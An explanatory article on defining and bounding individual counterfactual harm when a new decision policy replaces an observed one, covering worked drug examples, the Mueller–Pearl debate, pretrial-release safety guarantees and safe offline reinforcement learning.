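# Individual harm as a counterfactual comparison between a new policy and the observed one in sequential policy learning

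## What it means for a policy to harm an individual

In statistics and machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to a person's current situation. A hospital protocol that chooses a drug based on a patient's age and blood results is a policy, and so is a court's habit of releasing some defendants and detaining others. Policy learning uses records of past decisions to find a rule with better results. Most of this work tries to improve the average result over a population, which can rise while many people in that population end up worse off. A person suffers individual harm from a new policy if her outcome under it is worse than the outcome she would have had under the baseline, which is the policy used for comparison and usually the one already in use.

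That comparison is between two courses of events for the same person, only one of which happens. Most of the technical difficulty in the subject comes from this.

### Learning a policy from records

Each record holds a person's features (age, severity, test results), the action that somebody chose, and the outcome that followed, scored so that higher numbers are better. The policy behind those choices is the observed policy, also called the behaviour policy, the logging policy or the status quo. Under this policy, similar patients may be treated differently, for example because two doctors in one clinic prescribe differently. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each treatment for each set of features.

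The learner looks for a new policy with the highest expected outcome, which is the average outcome across the population if the new policy chose everyone's action. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes the offline setting, in which the learner has only a fixed set of logged records. Nobody has run the new policy, so the learner must estimate its expected outcome from choices that a different policy made. People work offline because trying out a new policy can be impractical or unethical, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) points out.

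Such estimates rely on two assumptions, which *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) states in their usual form. First, among people with the same recorded features, the choice of action must be unrelated to how they would respond to it. Second, the observed policy must have given every action at least some minimum probability. A randomised trial meets both assumptions by design. With hospital records, whether the first assumption holds is a matter of judgement, because doctors often act on information they don't record.

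### Four patients and two drugs

Suppose a clinic treats a chronic illness with either an old drug or a new one, and counts each patient's symptom-free days in the following month. Four patients have identical recorded features, and the clinic's observed policy gives patients like them each drug with probability one half. The numbers below are invented.

| Patient | Days with old drug | Days with new drug | Difference | Drug received |
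|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 20 | +12 | old |
| Ben | 16 | 10 | −6 | old |
| Chloe | 10 | 18 | +8 | new |
| Dan | 14 | 12 | −2 | new |
| Average | 12 | 15 | +3 | |

The two "days" columns contain potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s from randomised experiments to causal questions in general.

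A clinic only ever has four of the eight outcomes in this table: 8 for Ana, 16 for Ben, 18 for Chloe and 12 for Dan. Without the other four, it can't calculate any of the differences. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and a common reference is Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

Averages can still be estimated even though each patient's outcome on the other drug is missing. A coin flip decided who got which drug, so the two patients on the old drug can stand in for all four (mean 12), and so can the two on the new drug (mean 15). These means match those for all four patients exactly only because the numbers were chosen that way; real studies rely on large groups. The difference of 3 days is the average effect of the new drug. Because these four patients share their recorded features, it is also the conditional average effect, the mean difference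 between two actions among people with the same features. The records can also be used to estimate the expected outcome of a policy that nobody has tried, such as giving everyone the new drug. Chloe and Dan each had one chance in two of receiving it, so each counts twice, and the estimate is (2 × 18 + 2 × 12) / 4 = 15, compared with an average of 13.5 under the observed policy.

A learner that maximises the expected outcome will therefore give the new drug to all four. It cannot make an exception for Ben, because his record looks exactly like Ana's. The new policy also has what may be called average-effect safety, a guarantee that its expected outcome is no worse than the baseline's. Its expected outcome is in fact a day and a half better, even though Ben loses six days.

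### Harm, harm rate and harm size

Write Y(new policy) for a person's outcome when the new policy picks her action, and Y(baseline) for the same person's outcome when the baseline does. Then:

- individual harm is the event Y(new policy) < Y(baseline);
- the harm rate is the probability of that event, which is the share of people who suffer it, overall or in a given state;
- the harm size is the expected value of max{0, Y(baseline) − Y(new policy)}, so that people who suffer no harm count as zero and nobody's gain offsets anybody else's loss.

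Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, uses the harm rate for a change from any one policy to another and calls it the "fraction negatively affected". Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use the harm size. When the outcome is yes or no, scored 1 or 0, any loss is exactly 1, so the two measures are equal.

If the baseline is now the observed policy and everyone moves to the new drug, Ana gains 12 days and Ben loses 6. Chloe and Dan were already on the new drug, so nothing changes for them. The harm rate is 1/4 and the harm size is 6/4 = 1.5 days. The average benefit, computed the same way from the gains, is 12/4 = 3 days. Subtracting the harm size from this gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 days, the average gain the clinic would report.

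The subtraction in the example holds generally. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected outcome between an action and its default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Raising expected benefit and harm by the same amount therefore leaves the average outcome unchanged, so a learner that uses only the average has no basis for choosing the option with less harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first has a harm rate of zero and the second a harm rate of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it. Kallus gives a simpler example, in which each person has two yes-or-no outcomes, one with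 the change and one without, that are like independent fair coin flips. The average effect is zero, but the change makes a quarter of the population worse off.

### When decisions follow one another

A clinic treating a chronic illness makes a new decision each time the patient returns. The standard model for repeated decisions like these is the Markov decision process. At each step, a person is in some state, an action is taken, and the person has an immediate outcome and moves to a new state. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, define the process by the condition that the chances of the next state and outcome depend only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include any part of a patient's history that still affects what happens next.

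Comparing long courses requires a single number for each. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a common one, the discounted total outcome, which is the first outcome, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, and a low γ gives most of the weight to the near future.

An action in this setting affects both the outcome now and the state the person will be in at the next decision. A hypothetical fifth patient, Eva, would have 12 symptom-free days in each of three months under the observed policy. The new policy starts her on a stronger drug, which gives her 16 symptom-free days in the first month but damages her kidneys, and she has 9 in each of the next two. From the second month on, the comparison is therefore between Eva with healthy kidneys and Eva with damaged ones, rather than between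 two drugs for one patient in the same condition. With γ = 0.9, her total is 32.5 under the observed policy and 31.4 under the new one, so the new policy harms her. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 21 and 22.75, so it does not.

The missing information grows as well. Two drugs and ten monthly decisions allow 1,024 different courses of treatment, and each patient lives through one.

### The same idea in moral philosophy

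Philosophers reached this definition by a different route and call it the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Carlson (2018) argues against the account in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, but first gives its standard wording, that an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Someone who saves your life and breaks your leg in the process has probably benefited you overall, though the broken leg is still a harm in one respect. Hanna (2015), who defends the account in *Harm*, takes "without it" to mean in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, that is, the world most like ours apart from that event. The account has many opponents, but even one of them, Adam Wingårdh, describes counterfactual accounts as the dominant ones in the abstract of *The real problem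 with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026). Richens and colleagues turned the account into a formula but changed the comparison. They compare with a default action or policy that somebody has to name, rather than with what would have happened had the agent not acted.

### Baseline, outcome and coupling

Measuring individual harm requires three choices, and the first is that default, since, as Scauda and colleagues write, "harm is inherently relative." If the baseline in the drug example is the old drug for everyone instead of the observed policy, Dan counts as harmed by 2 days, although he gets the same treatment under the new policy as under the observed one. The harm rate doubles to 1/2, the harm size rises from 1.5 to 2 days, and the average gain rises from 1.5 to 3.

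The philosophers' hard cases also depend on the choice of baseline. In one that Carlson recounts, a man punches you and breaks your nose, but if he hadn't, you would have taken a worse blow from a baseball bat. The counterfactual account implies that he benefited you, which many people find absurd. In a case Hanna discusses, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them, which raises the question of whether he has harmed Robin or merely failed to benefit him. Hanna thinks he has harmed Robin slightly, provided that Robin would otherwise have got the clubs. The same question would arise if a clinic took Chloe off the new drug. She would lose 8 days compared with the observed policy, but nothing compared with a policy of giving everyone the old drug. The observed policy seems the more natural baseline for a change to existing practice, because people would otherwise go on receiving it,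 but using it also makes any faults of current practice part of the standard.

Whether a policy harms someone depends just as much on which outcome is compared. A count of symptom-free days leaves out side effects that do not show up as symptoms, so a patient with more of those days may not be better off on balance. In sequential problems, harm can be judged at each decision by immediate outcomes in the same state (per-decision harm) or by the total over the full course (whole-course harm). These two measures can give different answers. Suppose the old drug would have given Eva only 8 good days a month once her kidneys were damaged. The new drug then does better in each visit's comparison, 16 to 12 and then 9 to 8 twice, but her total at γ = 0.9 is lower than it would have been under the observed policy.

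The remaining choice concerns how each patient's outcome on one drug is paired with their outcome on the other, which no amount of data on separate groups can settle. In a very large hypothetical trial, equal shares of the old-drug group have 8, 10, 14 and 16 good days, and equal shares of the new-drug group have 10, 12, 18 and 20. The table of four patients fits these results, and under it half the patients do worse on the new drug than they would on the old. Pairing the numbers by rank (8 with 10, 10 with 12, 14 with 18 and 16 with 20) fits the results equally well, but then no patient does worse. The average effect is 3 days under both pairings.

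The harm rate depends on the coupling, an assumption about how one person's potential outcomes are related. Kallus proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, data alone determine the harm rate only in degenerate cases, where for practically every set of features, either the two policies choose the same action or one of the two actions leads to the same outcome for everyone with those features. In other cases, some researchers assume no coupling and report bounds, the lowest and highest harm rates compatible with the data. Li and colleagues assume a correlation between the two potential outcomes and recommend varying it to see how much the results change. Richens and colleagues use a complete causal model, which implies a coupling. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as theirs, argues against the counterfactual definition and compares it with an "interventionist"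 notion of harm that does not need the joint distribution of the two outcomes.

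## A drug with the same average benefit for men and women but different harm

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives the best-known example of a harm that averages conceal. In a randomised trial of a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease, 490 of 1,000 men survive with the drug and 210 of 1,000 without it. For women the figures are 489 and 210. The drug raises survival by about 28 percentage points in both sexes, so the trial gives a doctor no reason to treat men and women differently. Yet in the example the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, while it harms no women.

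Each person belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it. Mueller and Pearl give the share of people the drug would save and the share it would kill, and the other two shares follow from the survival rates.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive only with the drug (saved) | 28% | 49% |
| Survive only without the drug (harmed) | 0% | 21% |
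| Survive either way | 21% | 0% |
| Die either way | 51% | 30% |
| *Total surviving with the drug* | 49% | 49% |
| *Total surviving without the drug* | 21% | 21% |

The baseline here is giving nobody the drug. The drug poses no risk to women, but a man who takes it has about a one in five chance of dying because of it.

### Benefit minus harm

The people who survive with the drug are those it saves plus those who survive either way. The people who survive without it are those it would kill plus, again, those who survive either way. If p1 and p0 are the survival rates with and without the drug, then:

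- p1 = benefit rate + share who survive either way
- p0 = harm rate + share who survive either way

Subtracting the second line from the first gives benefit rate − harm rate = p1 − p0, which is the identity that Richens and colleagues proved, applied to a yes-or-no outcome. The difference is 28 − 0 = 28 for women and 49 − 21 = 28 for men. A trial estimates p1 and p0, so it determines this difference but not the benefit and harm rates separately.

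The survival rates do limit how large or small the harm rate can be. Anyone the drug harms would survive without it, so the harm rate is at most p0. The same person would die with it, so the harm rate is also at most 1 − p1. At the lower end, neither rate can be negative, and if the benefit rate is at least zero, the harm rate is at least p0 − p1. Together:

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

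These are called Fréchet bounds. Here the lower bound is max(0, 0.21 − 0.49) = 0 and the upper bound is min(0.21, 0.51) = 0.21. The trial is therefore compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 21%, and with any benefit rate from 28% to 49%, in either sex. Mueller and Pearl's women are at the lower end of both ranges and their men are at the upper end.

The identity also affects the number of patients doctors need to treat to prevent one death, a figure they often use. Trialists calculate it as 1/(p1 − p0), which is about 3.6 for both sexes here. Mueller and Pearl argue that it should be one divided by the benefit rate, because the average effect is the benefit rate minus the rate of deaths the drug causes. For men that gives about 2.

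### Adding what people choose for themselves

To compare the drug's harm in men and women, Mueller and Pearl add a survey of patients who chose whether to take it. In each sex, 70% took the drug. Among men, 70% of both takers and non-takers survived. Among women, 27% of takers and 70% of non-takers survived.

The assumption that people's choices are unrelated to how they would respond to the drug often fails in such a survey. Mueller and Pearl use this failure, because the choices then give information about the response that a trial loses by assigning the drug at random.

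In the survey, 70% of men took the drug and 70% of those men survived, so takers who survived make up 49% of all men. In the trial, 49% of men survive when given the drug. The takers who survived therefore account for every man who could survive on the drug, and every non-taker would have died on it. Similarly, 30% of men in the survey went without the drug and 70% of them survived, which is 21% of all men. This equals the trial's survival rate without the drug, so every taker would have died without it. The drug therefore saved the 49% of men who took it and survived, and would have killed the 21% who survived without it.

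Among women, the non-takers who survived are also 21% of the total, and they account for every woman who would survive without the drug. The takers who died are 51% of all women (73% of the 70% who took it). That equals the trial's death rate on the drug, so they account for every woman who would die on it. A woman harmed by the drug would die on it but survive without it, so she would have to be in both groups. The groups don't overlap, so the drug harms no women.

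Mueller and Pearl chose their numbers to produce these exact matches, and mention that they set the women's figure at 489 instead of 490 to get clean values. In general, a survey only narrows the bounds on the harm rate, which can be calculated with formulas that Jin Tian and Pearl published in 2000. One of the terms these formulas add to the lower bound is the survival rate in the survey minus p1. For men this is 70% − 49% = 21%. If more people survive when they choose for themselves than when everyone takes the drug, then the drug must be one that would kill some of the non-takers. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) keeps the trial results but invents a different survey, in which 20% of all patients take the drug and survive, 50% take it and die, 10% go without and survive, and 20% go without and die. The harm rate then lies between 0 and 12%.

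The method requires that a person who takes the drug by choice would have had the same outcome if a trial had assigned it, and that the trial and the survey cover the same population. The takers and non-takers need not be comparable. Mueller and Pearl concede in a footnote that clinical experts rarely rely on the first condition, because taking part in a study creates its own fears and expectations. The second condition is also hard to meet, because trials recruit by strict health criteria. Dawid and Senn cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis patients, which had two parts with nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed in important ways at the start, and outcomes differed between the parts even among patients on the same drug. A trial and a market survey are likely to differ more than these two parts did.

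The trial and survey figures for men are also only just compatible. If 48% of men had survived on the drug in the trial instead of 49%, the survey would contain more men who took the drug and survived than the trial result allows. Dawid and Senn point out that such a contradiction, if chance can't explain it, is evidence that the assumptions are false.

### Tightening the bounds with recorded features

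Kallus uses a single dataset, either from a trial or from records that meet the usual assumptions. He calculates the Fréchet bounds separately for each group of people with the same recorded features, then averages the bounds over the population. He proves that the resulting range is sharp, meaning that no narrower range is justified without further assumptions.

Splitting Mueller and Pearl's trial by sex does not narrow the bounds on the harm rate, because the survival rates are the same for men and women. But suppose a blood test divides the men into two equal groups (the numbers are invented). In group A, 94% survive with the drug and 10% without it. In group B, 4% survive with it and 32% without it. The overall rates are still 49% and 21%. The harm rate is between 0 and 6% in group A and between 28% and 32% in group B, so it is between 14% and 19% among all men. Without the blood test,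 the bounds are 0 and 21%.

All of the lower bound comes from group B, where the drug makes the average outcome worse. Kallus notes that, in general, the lower bound adds up the average losses of the groups whose conditional average effect is negative. If the average effect is positive for every set of recorded features, the lower bound is zero, however many people the treatment harms. For the same reason, nobody can prove from such data that the best policy based on the features harms anyone. In the blood-test example, that policy treats group A and leaves group B untreated, and the share of men who would have done better with the opposite decision is between 0 and 5%.

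The features help more when they predict outcomes better. In a simulation by Kallus, the bounds were 0 to 50% when the features predicted nothing, and they narrowed toward a single value of 25% as the features became more predictive.

Kallus's empirical case uses a large randomised experiment with unemployed people in France, published by Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand in 2014. Participants received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome is whether they found work within six months. Kallus considers a hypothetical switch from private to public counselling. The average effect is slightly positive, so a policymaker might well make the switch, especially if it saved money. The lower bound on the harm rate is zero when the analysis uses no features of the participants. When it uses the features recorded before the programme began, the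 lower bound and the lower limit of its confidence interval are both above zero, so some people would find work under the private programme but stay unemployed under the public one. The same holds for a change from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

Kallus calls these features "somewhat uninformative", yet they were enough to reveal harm that the overall average did not show. The method doesn't identify which individuals are harmed. He suggests starting with people whose conditional average effect is negative, though others may also be harmed.

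### The case against acting on harm rates

Dawid and Senn think the whole approach is "dangerously misguided". In standard decision theory, a doctor gives each patient the treatment with the better expected outcome, given what is known about that patient. Applying this rule to everyone produces as many survivors as the available information allows. Any rule that sometimes departs from it because of a harm rate must produce fewer.

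Dawid and Senn give the example of a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" to mean that the benefit rate must be more than three times the harm rate. For men, the benefit rate is 49% and the harm rate is 21%, so the doctor withholds the drug, and 21% of men survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it difficult to call this ethical.

Mueller and Pearl chose the ratio of three, and men would get the drug at any ratio below 49/21, or about 2.3. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) treats their proposal as a generalisation of the standard rule, with an adjustable extra weight on harm. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) works out how large that weight can be before the unknown harm rate matters. If the doctor subtracts λ times the harm rate from the average effect, the trial alone justifies treatment for any λ up to the average effect divided by the upper bound on harm.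 Here that is 0.28/0.21, or about 1.3, which is equivalent to the ratio of 2.3 because the average effect already counts each harm once. A doctor with a lower λ would treat both sexes without the survey. One with λ = 2 would need the survey, and would then treat women but not men.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) similarly warn in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that when the outcome is death, policies that give special weight to this kind of harm will in general lead to more deaths. They add that nobody can check afterwards whether such a policy worked, since each patient's outcome under the other treatment stays unknown. Dawid and Senn go further and doubt that there is any such outcome to know, because they think a fixed outcome for the treatment not taken makes sense only in a fully deterministic world.

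When bounds show only that the harm rate is between 0 and 21%, a decision-maker also needs a rule for handling that uncertainty, such as preparing for the worst outcome or minimising the greatest possible regret. Sarvet and Stensrud observe that different rules can lead to different decisions even with unlimited data. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, assume the worst case and set a limit on harm that holds for every coupling, which means treating fewer people.

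Sarvet and Stensrud offer another definition, under which a treatment does "interventionist" harm if people with the same known features have a worse expected outcome with it than without it. They think this is closer to how medicine works. A doctor meets the standard of care by prescribing a new drug that trials have found to be as good as the old one, even if some patients would have done better on the old one. Under this definition, giving the drug to a man is not harmful if the doctor knows nothing else about him.

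### Mueller and Pearl's reply, and the men who refuse the drug

Mueller and Pearl replied that counterfactual reasoning is vital to good decisions, and compared it to the use of imaginary numbers in engineering. They cited the drug example as evidence, because the average effect among men is favourable and the danger appears only in the counterfactual analysis.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that this comparison is unfair because Mueller and Pearl use the survey in only one of the two analyses. With the survey, one can estimate average effects separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would refuse it. In both groups, 70% survive if their choice is followed and none survive if it is not. A doctor can therefore achieve 70% survival by asking each man whether he wants the drug and following his choice, without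 calculating a harm rate.

Dawid and Senn prove that, in general, trial data alone imply a harm rate above zero only when the average effect is adverse. Trial and survey data together imply a harm rate above zero only when the average effect is adverse among patients who would choose the treatment or among those who would refuse it. They also show that whenever the combined data give an exact harm rate, knowing a patient's preference is enough to predict the outcome of at least one option with certainty.

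This refutes the claim that the example requires counterfactual reasoning. But the result covers only the detection of harm, and a decision-maker may also care about harm that the data cannot exclude. In Dawid and Senn's own altered survey, the drug improves average survival among both takers and non-takers, so neither analysis detects harm, but the drug could still be killing up to 12% of patients. Whether to give that possibility extra weight is a question of values. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) derives such preferences from a set of axioms and concludes that they are coherent, and that statisticians shouldn't tell decision-makers what to value. That seems right, but coherence is a weak requirement. A man who doesn't know which type he is has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it, and it is hard to see how he benefits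 if a doctor withholds it to protect him.

The case for counting harm is stronger when doing so doesn't reduce the expected number of survivors. Scauda and colleagues argue that women should get the drug before men if there isn't enough for everyone. With 100 men, 100 women and 100 doses, the expected number of survivors is 70 whichever sex receives the drug, but giving it to the men kills 21 who would have lived. They add the proviso "without further information", which matters because if the doctor can ask the men what they want, those who would choose the drug should come first. Each dose given to one of these men adds 0.7 expected survivors, compared with about 0.28 for a woman.

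The results also depend on the baseline. Both sides compare the drug with no drug, although 70% of men in the survey already take it. Compared with that observed policy, giving the drug to every man would lower survival from 70% to 49%. It would kill the 21% of men who now survive by avoiding the drug and save nobody, so comparing average survival would be enough to reject it. For women, the same change would raise survival from 40% to 49% and harm no one.

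## Pretrial release: what a guarantee on the average does and does not promise

Comparing average survival was enough to rule out giving Mueller and Pearl's drug to every man. Most safety guarantees in policy learning also compare averages. They limit the chance that a new policy has a lower expected outcome than the one already in use. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops such a guarantee for a tool that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial.

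### A rule without exceptions

The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores each arrestee's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime. It also has a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. Arrestees can get up to 6 points towards the flag for factors such as earlier violent convictions. Anyone with 4 or more gets the flag, and the tool then recommends cash bail with the closest supervision.

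Ben-Michael and colleagues had data from an experiment with 1,891 first arrests, all before one judge. The experiment randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, and the judge saw it in 948 cases. The assessment itself followed a fixed rule. An arrestee with 5 points always had the flag, so no record shows how such a person fares when the assessment lacks it. In the example of four patients and two drugs, Chloe and Dan each counted twice because they had a one-in-two chance of receiving the new drug. For an arrestee with 5 points, the chance of an assessment without the flag is zero, so the same calculation would require dividing by zero.

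The county can therefore estimate a new rule's expected outcome from its records only for cases where the new rule agrees with the old one. For the other cases, it has to rely on assumptions, no matter how many more cases it collects under the old rule.

### The worst case over compatible models

At each points total, the researchers compare cases in which the judge saw the assessment with cases in which the judge did not, to estimate how much seeing it changed the share of arrestees who committed no new violent crime. For totals of 0 to 3, this is the effect of an assessment without the flag, and for totals of 4 or more, it is the effect of one with the flag. To estimate what would happen if people with 4 or 5 points lost the flag, the researchers have to extrapolate the effect without the flag from the lower totals.

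They do so by limiting how much each effect can change from one total to the next. In the data, the largest change between neighbouring totals was 1.6 percentage points without the flag and 43.3 with it. The researchers multiply these figures by a factor between 1 and 10, with higher factors being more cautious. At a factor of 3, the effect without the flag can change by up to 4.8 percentage points per step, so results for people with 3 points are informative about people with 5. The effect with the flag can change by up to 130 percentage points per step, which excludes almost nothing. The data can therefore support taking the flag away from some people, but not giving it to more.

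A compatible model is any pattern of effects that respects these limits and fits the data. For each candidate rule, the researchers find the compatible model under which it does worst, and they choose the rule whose worst result is best. They measure results by a utility, which is u if the arrestee commits no new violent crime and 0 otherwise, with 1 subtracted in either case if the arrestee gets the flag. They subtract 1 because a flag can lead to detention, which is expensive for the county and damaging for the arrestee. The number u represents how bad a new violent crime is relative to a flag.

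Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people with 4 points commit no new violent crime when they have the flag, and that without it the figure is between 85% and 95% under the compatible models. If u is 7, keeping the flag is worth 7 × 0.90 − 1 = 5.3 and dropping it is worth at least 7 × 0.85 = 5.95, so the new policy drops it. If u is 25, keeping the flag is worth 21.5 and dropping it is worth between 21.25 and 23.75. The new policy then keeps the flag because dropping it could be worse, although dropping it would be better over most of that range.

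The chosen rule is safe if the true model is among the compatible ones. The old rule is one of the candidates, and its improvement over itself is zero under every model, so the rule with the best worst case must have a worst-case improvement of at least zero. The true improvement is therefore at least zero too.

A "safe" rule can still leave some subgroup worse off, because the guarantee covers only the average over all arrestees. The guarantee also fails if the assumed limits on the effects are wrong. Even if they are right, sampling error remains. For the flag threshold, the researchers set their confidence level at 80%, so the guarantee holds with roughly that probability, up to an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. They also stress that the guarantee applies to the utility set by the policymaker and does not extend to people with different priorities.

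The guarantee protects individuals even less. With u = 7, dropping the flag counts as an improvement as long as it raises the rate of new violent crime among people who are no longer flagged by less than one in seven. A new rule could pass this test and still lead to assaults that the old rule would have prevented, and the data do not record outcomes for the victims of those assaults.

### A more lenient flag

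For any u up to 7, the method raises the threshold from 4 points to 6, even at the most cautious factor, 10. This removes the flag from 95% of the people who now have it. Among arrestees with more than 4 points, showing the judge the assessment raised the rate of cash bail decisions by over 30 percentage points, but violent crime did not fall correspondingly among those with 5 points. If u is high enough (13 or more at a factor of 3), the method keeps the old threshold.

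The researchers also tried changing the weights on the risk factors instead of the threshold. If a violent crime is considered no worse than a flag, the resulting rule never flags anyone. If it is considered worse, but less than 14 times as bad, the rule gives less weight than the original to violent convictions and to a violent current offence. At 14 times or more, the rule is the same as the original.

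Ben-Michael and colleagues leave the choice of u to policymakers and the communities affected. As a rough benchmark, they cite a survey by Stevenson and Mayson, in which half of the respondents rated an assault as bad as between five days and six months in detention. If a flag were as bad as a month in detention, u would be between 1/6 and 6, and the flag would change. But a flag is not as bad as that, so the right u may be higher.

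The method did not change the other two scores or the bail recommendations. Those two scores have six levels each, so the records contain too few of the comparisons needed for extrapolation. For bail, the relevant sample was too small. Among people with a new-crime score of 3, the tool had recommended cash bail only three times. The researchers say that this lack of strong evidence for change does not make the existing rules desirable.

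### Guarantees for sequences of decisions

Researchers call the same idea safe policy improvement when it is applied to repeated decisions. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the usual form of guarantee, which is that with high probability J(new policy) ≥ J(observed policy) − ζ, where J is a policy's expected total outcome over the whole sequence and ζ is a small loss. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) treats ζ as a loss the user is willing to accept. A policy can therefore count as an "improvement" in this sense and still be slightly worse than current practice.

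A 95% guarantee allows a 5% chance that misleading records led the learner to choose a policy with too low an average. It does not limit the share of people who do worse, so a policy could be certain to meet the condition on the average and still harm half of them.

One way to obtain such a guarantee is to test the new policy before adopting it. In high-confidence policy improvement, the learner sets aside some of the records, uses them to calculate a lower confidence limit for the new policy's expected outcome, and adopts the policy only if that limit exceeds the baseline's value.

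Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead make the learning algorithm cautious by having it copy the observed policy wherever the data are thin. Suppose doctors give patients in a certain state drug A half the time, drug B 40% of the time and drug C 10% of the time, and there are too few records of C to judge it. The new policy still gives C 10% of the time, and the other 90% of the time it gives whichever of A and B has the better estimated total. The method requires the observed policy, which is often not written down when people make the decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove that the guarantee also holds when the learner estimates that policy from the records.

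This protects patients from changes that rest on little evidence, but it does not protect a patient who does well on A and badly on B if there are thousands of records of both in that patient's state.

Recent work adds limits on dangerous events. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine safe policy improvement with a shield, which allows only actions that the data and a list of unsafe states show to be safe with high probability. In their experiments, the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train a policy to raise the total outcome where the safety constraints seem possible to satisfy, and to reduce violations elsewhere.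 *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) examines a method that selects whole recorded sequences with no safety cost and imitates them, because selecting single steps breaks the connection between one decision and the next. All of these methods use information about which states or sequences are dangerous, but none determines whether the same person would have avoided the danger under the old policy.

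### Subgroups, tails and adverse events

A policymaker can also require that the average not fall in any subgroup. As a step toward this, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2026) limit the expected share of units in subgroups whose average outcome would be worse under the new rule. Their paper, *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, revisits a security assessment that the US military used in the Vietnam War. Subgroup averages can reveal losses that an overall average conceals, and finer subgroups reveal more of them. But a subgroup average can still conceal harm to individuals, as with Mueller and Pearl's drug, which improves average survival in both sexes but kills 21% of men.

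Limits on tail losses protect the people with the worst outcomes. A common measure is conditional value at risk, which at the 5% level is the average outcome of the worst-off 5%. A policy passes if this average does not fall, or stays above a set minimum. The worst-off 5% may be different people under the new policy than under the old one, and the measure doesn't show this change. A limit on the largest individual losses would reflect it, but applying that limit requires knowing each person's outcome under both policies.

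In medicine the concern is often a particular side effect. In *Policy learning under constraint*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) look for the policy with the best average primary outcome among those that raise the probability of an adverse event by no more than a chosen amount, compared with treating nobody. If no policy their procedure considers meets the limit, they recommend treating nobody.

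This limit compares two rates. If 10% of untreated patients and 12% of treated patients have a stroke, the treatment may cause strokes in 2% of patients, or it may cause them in 12% and prevent them in the 10% who would otherwise have had one. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues assume that treatment does not lower the event rate in any group of patients with the same features, which is compatible with both possibilities. They also mention a stronger condition, that anyone who would have the event without treatment would also have it with treatment. Under that condition, the treatment prevents no strokes, so the 2-point rise equals the share of patients in whom it causes one. The limit on the rate is then a limit on individual harm, at least for this one event. Some methods for drug dosing and vehicle control count only the violations that the learner caused.

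### An exchange that leaves every distribution unchanged

Suppose a court replaces one release rule with another, and the outcome is whether an arrestee has a job a year later (1 for yes, 0 for no). For half of the arrestees, the outcome is 0 under the old rule and 1 under the new one, and for the other half it is the reverse.

Under both rules, half of the arrestees have a job, so the mean is 0.5, the worst-off 5% average 0, and the unemployment rate is 50%. Because the distribution of outcomes is the same, any criterion that depends only on that distribution must treat this change like one that affects nobody. If the two halves have the same recorded features, subgroup averages don't change either. Yet the new rule harms half of the arrestees, so the harm rate and the harm size are both 0.5.

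The same exchange can happen in a sequential problem, with a good and a bad total in place of 1 and 0. Limiting an event to zero prevents the exchange for that event, because the policy then cannot cause anyone to suffer it. Any limit above zero still allows some people to suffer the event in place of others.

### How average safety and individual harm are related

Let D be a person's outcome under the new policy minus their outcome under the baseline. The policy harms that person if D is below zero, and it is safe on average if the mean of D is at least zero.

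If the policy harms nobody, D is never negative, so its mean can't be negative overall or in any subgroup. The tails can't get worse either, because if nobody's outcome falls, the number of people below any given level can't rise. The absence of individual harm is therefore stronger than all of these criteria.

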